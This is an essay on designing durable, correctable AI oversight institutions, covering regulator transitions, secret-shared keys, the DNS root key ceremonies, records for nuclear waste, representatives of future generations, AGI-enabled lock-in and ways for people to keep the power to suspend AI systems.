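The Joint Aviation Authorities, an association of European regulators, had developed common safety rules since 1970, but a rule generally took effect in a country only once that country adopted it. In July 2002 the European Union created an aviation safety agency with legal powers. The agency took over the approval of aircraft designs in September 2003, gained authority over pilots and airlines through a second law in 2008, and fully replaced the association's central office in mid-2009.

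The agency kept most of the association's technical rules, and aircraft that already had approval did not need to be approved again. Pending applications also carried over. Airbus had applied for approval of the A380 in 2001 under the old arrangements, and the agency granted it in December 2006.

The agency began with too few staff and paid national regulators to do much of the work, although those regulators were losing their own powers. In 2006 a British parliamentary committee severely criticised its management and funding. Countries outside the European Union lost influence. Turkey, for example, had been a full member of the association but had no vote in the agency.

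The main difference between a transition of 100 days and one of several years was whether trained staff moved to the new body. A government replacing an AI regulator should therefore let the two bodies overlap, so that the successor could pick old cases at random and try to reconstruct them from the files while people who can explain a missing document still work at the old one.

### Keys that no single person holds

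A regulator uses digital keys to decrypt sealed evidence and to sign its orders and the hashes of its tamper-evident logs. An official who alone holds a key can lose it, misuse it or refuse to hand it over. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, divides a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can reconstruct it, while any smaller group learns nothing about it.

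Take a secret of 42, five holders and a threshold of three. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random curve that equals 42 at zero, such as

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 3x²

and gives each holder one point on it: f(1) = 50, f(2) = 64, f(3) = 84, f(4) = 110 and f(5) = 142. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work back to its value at zero. Holders 1, 2 and 3 do it like this:

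3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42

A curve can pass through the two points and any possible secret. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number, so two shares don't even narrow the range of possible secrets.

The choice of threshold is a compromise between losing the key and having it stolen. If each of n holders is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k are available is

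Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. The same formula gives the chance of theft if p is the probability that an attacker compromises a holder. With five holders who are each available 90% of the time and each compromised with 5% probability, the results are as follows.

| Holders needed | Key can be used | Attacker gets the key |
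|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.00003% |

Requiring three holders is a good choice here, but the figures depend heavily on the holders being compromised independently of one another. An added 1% chance that a single event compromises everyone, such as a flaw in a shared device or an order from one minister, raises the risk of theft from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The holders should therefore answer to different institutions, such as the regulator, a court, the public audit office, a university and a regulator abroad.

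### Reissuing the shares

Holders also retire, die or lose their shares. If each has a 5% chance per year of losing their share for good, and nobody replaces them, there is about a 32% chance that fewer than three shares will be left after ten years.

The holders can renew their shares without changing the secret by adding a second random curve that equals zero at x = 0. Adding 2x + x² raises the five shares by 3, 8, 15, 24 and 35, to 53, 72, 99, 134 and 177. Holders 1, 2 and 3 still recover the secret, since 3 × 53 − 3 × 72 + 99 = 42. A thief who combines an old share of 50 with the new shares 72 and 99 gets 33 instead. Three old shares would still reveal the secret, so the holders have to destroy their old shares. Maram, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CHURP*, note that renewal protects the secret only if an attacker never collects enough shares between one renewal and the next.

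*Pivot* (2026), a cryptography paper, describes a similar method for passing the secret to entirely new people. In the example, holders 1, 2 and 3 start from 150, −192 and 84, the terms they would have used to recover the secret. Each hides their own term in a fresh random curve and sends one point on it to every new holder. Each new holder adds up the points they receive, and the total is a valid share of the secret, 42, which nobody has ever seen. The new group can be larger than the old one and have a different threshold.

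Creating a new key instead would mean telling everyone who relies on the old one, and they would have to update their systems. But if the old key is passed on, a dishonest holder could send points from a curve that hides a different number, which would change the key without anyone noticing. The protocol in *Pivot* therefore makes each old holder prove that their contribution matches their share. An attacker might also control two old holders and two new ones during the handover, giving them four shares when three are enough to recover the key. To address this, Maram and colleagues temporarily raise the threshold, in this case to five.

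### The internet's root key

One of the internet's most important cryptographic keys has been in shared custody since 2010. The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has forged the answers. The chain of signatures begins with this root key, which the nonprofit ICANN manages through its IANA service.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the device that holds the root zone's key-signing key. Another seven volunteers hold shares of a key that protects the backups, and five of them can restore that key after a disaster. None of these people may be affiliated with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Each holder of a recovery share must prove once a year that they still have it. The policy publishes the officers'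 PIN, 11223344, which is the same for every card, so security has to depend on the safes, the witnesses and the separation of the holders.

IANA routinely replaces its trusted community representatives. Its *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 officers at two sites and seven recovery holders. Only four of the original 21 are still serving, and 12 vetted candidates are ready to step in. When the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, a recovery holder, died in 2021, six others remained, and a recovery needs five. His successor took over in 2022. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, retiring holders attend a final ceremony to pass on their credentials, and recovery holders travel to a ceremony every five years to have their cards tested or updated.

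The system has also kept working when people could not travel. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that a normal ceremony approves three months of working keys. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, the ceremony approved nine months' worth, and the next one did the same. Equipment can also disrupt ceremonies. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed one by several days.

Replacing the root key itself is harder, because computers all over the world must be updated to trust the new one. ICANN had planned the first replacement for 2017 but postponed it for a year after data showed that many network operators were not ready. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives a timetable for the second replacement, with a long overlap between the two keys. IANA published the new key in January 2025, while the old one was still in use and could authenticate it, and the new key took over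 on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, relays ICANN's statement, made four days later, that the change had gone as planned, though ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

An AI regulator that is due to close could do the same by signing and publishing its successor's key at least a year in advance. The precedent is weaker for keys that unlock disputed evidence or stop a system, because a company or a minister may badly want three key holders not to attend, whereas almost everybody wants the root ceremonies to succeed.

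### Memory for nuclear waste

Some records have to outlast every institution that now looks after them. Radioactive waste can stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, ran a project from 2011 to 2018 on how later generations could find out where the waste is and what it contains.

Information can pass from one generation of archivists, officials and local residents to the next, or it can reach people in the far future directly, for example through markers on the site. Either route can fail, so the agency's 2019 final report recommends using many methods at once. It describes 35, including archives, land-use records, museums, markers and international agreements. American disposal rules don't let planners count on institutions to provide guards and maintenance for more than 100 years after disposal.

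The agency also recommends keeping two selections of documents. A key information file covers the essentials of a site for ordinary readers in a few dozen pages, with copies in many places. A larger set of essential records is for specialists who may one day have to repair the site or dig there. Sorting matters because a complete archive can be nearly as unhelpful as none. France's waste agency keeps records of its closed Manche site on long-lasting paper in two places and has asked outsiders to try to find answers in them.

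The welfare regulator could write a similar short file explaining what the system decided, whom it wrongly refused, which orders remain in force, and where to find the full logs and the people who hold the keys. AI records need to last for decades rather than millennia, but even that is difficult. If a wrong decision at 25 reduces someone's pension at 67, the evidence has to survive for 42 years. A paper record can't preserve a working model, and the weights are useless without compatible software and chips. The archive therefore also needs the software and a large set of inputs and outputs that the regulator recorded while the model still ran.

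### Speaking for people who are not born yet

Good records let later generations learn what earlier ones decided but give them no say in it. Some countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. Jones, O’Brien and Ryan (2024) compare six such institutions in *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making*.

Israel's parliament set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could give an opinion on any bill that he thought affected future generations, and could initiate bills himself. Jones and colleagues list a veto among his powers, though in practice this mostly let him delay a vote while he prepared an opinion. When his five-year term ended, parliament did not replace him, apparently to save money. Some members had also come to resent his interference in their work.

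Hungary's commissioner, established in 2008, had stronger legal powers. He investigated complaints about the constitutional right to a healthy environment, handled more than 200 substantial cases a year, and could demand an end to harmful activity, with police backing. The law barred anyone who had recently belonged to a political party from the post. These powers and rules did not protect the office when the Fidesz party won a large majority and wrote a new constitution. From 2012 the government merged four commissioners' offices into one and reduced the role to a deputy's post with much weaker powers and less money.

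Wales took a middle course with a 2015 Act that requires public bodies to consider the long term. Since 2016, a commissioner has advised these bodies and reviewed their work. Under the Act, a public body must publish its response to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject one if it has a good reason, so in practice the commissioner has to persuade people. Jones and colleagues nevertheless describe the recommendations as binding.

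The best-known success in Wales is the cancellation of a planned motorway around Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. The commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed the road, but a planning inspector recommended building it. The first minister cited the cost and the environmental damage when he cancelled it in 2019, so it is unclear how much Howe influenced the decision. The Act is also hard to enforce. In 2019, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure because its duties were too general.

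Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted since 1993 with hardly any formal power. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs from all parties, and the government has tended to adopt its responses to official reports on the country's future. Jones and colleagues suggest that the committee has enough power to matter but not enough to provoke a serious attack.

We can't prove from a handful of countries with very different politics that power shortens an institution's life, but the explanation is plausible. An official who blocks projects on behalf of future people makes enemies among current voters, and future people can't vote. An AI body for future generations would probably last longer if it had the right to see evidence and demand a public answer, and left the power to give orders with a regulator. It would also need supporters in several parties before the first change of government.

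### Institutions that last too long

A durable institution is dangerous if it enforces a mistake. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI could make institutions stable for millions of years. The argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. The paper defines lock-in as the point when the long-term outcome of some important feature of the world is no longer very uncertain, because most of the outcomes that were once possible no longer are.

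The argument has three steps:

1. **Memory.** People could store their goals in AI systems that apply them to new situations, and use error correction and copies in many places to keep those goals intact.
2. **Loyalty.** Human officials have aims of their own and eventually retire. An institution run by AI could restart its systems from a tested state, ask an unaltered copy about any difficult decision, and take a majority vote among many copies to cancel out random drift.
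3. **Defence.** If most of the world's economic and military powers supported such an institution, it could watch for potential rivals and stop them from becoming strong enough to replace it.

The paper claims that this is feasible, not that it is likely. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue intended goals, and that almost nobody may want to create an institution they could never change. The third step also assumes a concentration of power far beyond any today.

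A milder form of lock-in could occur without any of these assumptions. If every welfare office in a country relied on one AI system for 30 years, and no caseworker could decide a claim without it, parliament could still repeal the rules but would have nobody to carry out new ones. Staff turnover weakens a regulator's memory, but it also brings in people who question old rules. Lawyers inside the Dutch and Australian governments objected to those governments' welfare schemes. Unlike a varied human staff, ten thousand copies of one model might all raise the same objection or all fail to raise any.

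*AGI and Lock-in* points out that stability also has benefits, because people who want democracy to survive need some protection against its enemies. The same methods could preserve free elections or a dictatorship.

### Keeping the right to change the rules

People have long disputed whether one generation may bind another. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that laws should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that later generations inherit benefits as well as burdens, and that regular lapses would leave property and government uncertain. He added that people tacitly accept a law if they could repeal it but don't.

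Madison's case against automatic expiry was stronger than the case for it. But his argument about consent works only if repeal is a real possibility, because people can't tacitly accept an AI institution they have no means of changing.

| Design | How later people can change it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A core that nobody may amend, like the protection of human dignity in Germany's constitution | Only by replacing the constitution | A mistake in the core is very hard to correct |
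| Amendment by a large majority | By winning broad support | A minority can keep a bad rule in place |
| Expiry unless legislators renew it | By doing nothing | Useful protection can lapse by accident |
| A vote at fixed intervals, with the rules continuing in the meantime | By voting for change on a known date | The vote can become a formality |

Every 20 years, New York State's voters decide whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. They declined in 2017, and the constitution stayed in force.

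This approach suits AI oversight best. A regulator's powers would continue, but the legislature should vote publicly every few years on its technical standards and on any AI system that helps enforce them. Any unamendable core should be very small. It could say that people, acting through elected institutions, can always withdraw authority from an AI system, and that no AI system may decide who has this right. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. The core should provide this kind of stability, with the living electorate as those people.

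Shared keys can support these rules. Any three of five holders could suspend an AI system's power to enforce decisions, while extending that power would require a vote in the legislature and four holders. On the earlier figures, a suspension would be possible 99.1% of the time and an extension 91.9%. The lower figure is acceptable because a late extension usually does less harm than a late suspension. Agencies would still need a fallback for when a suspension takes effect.
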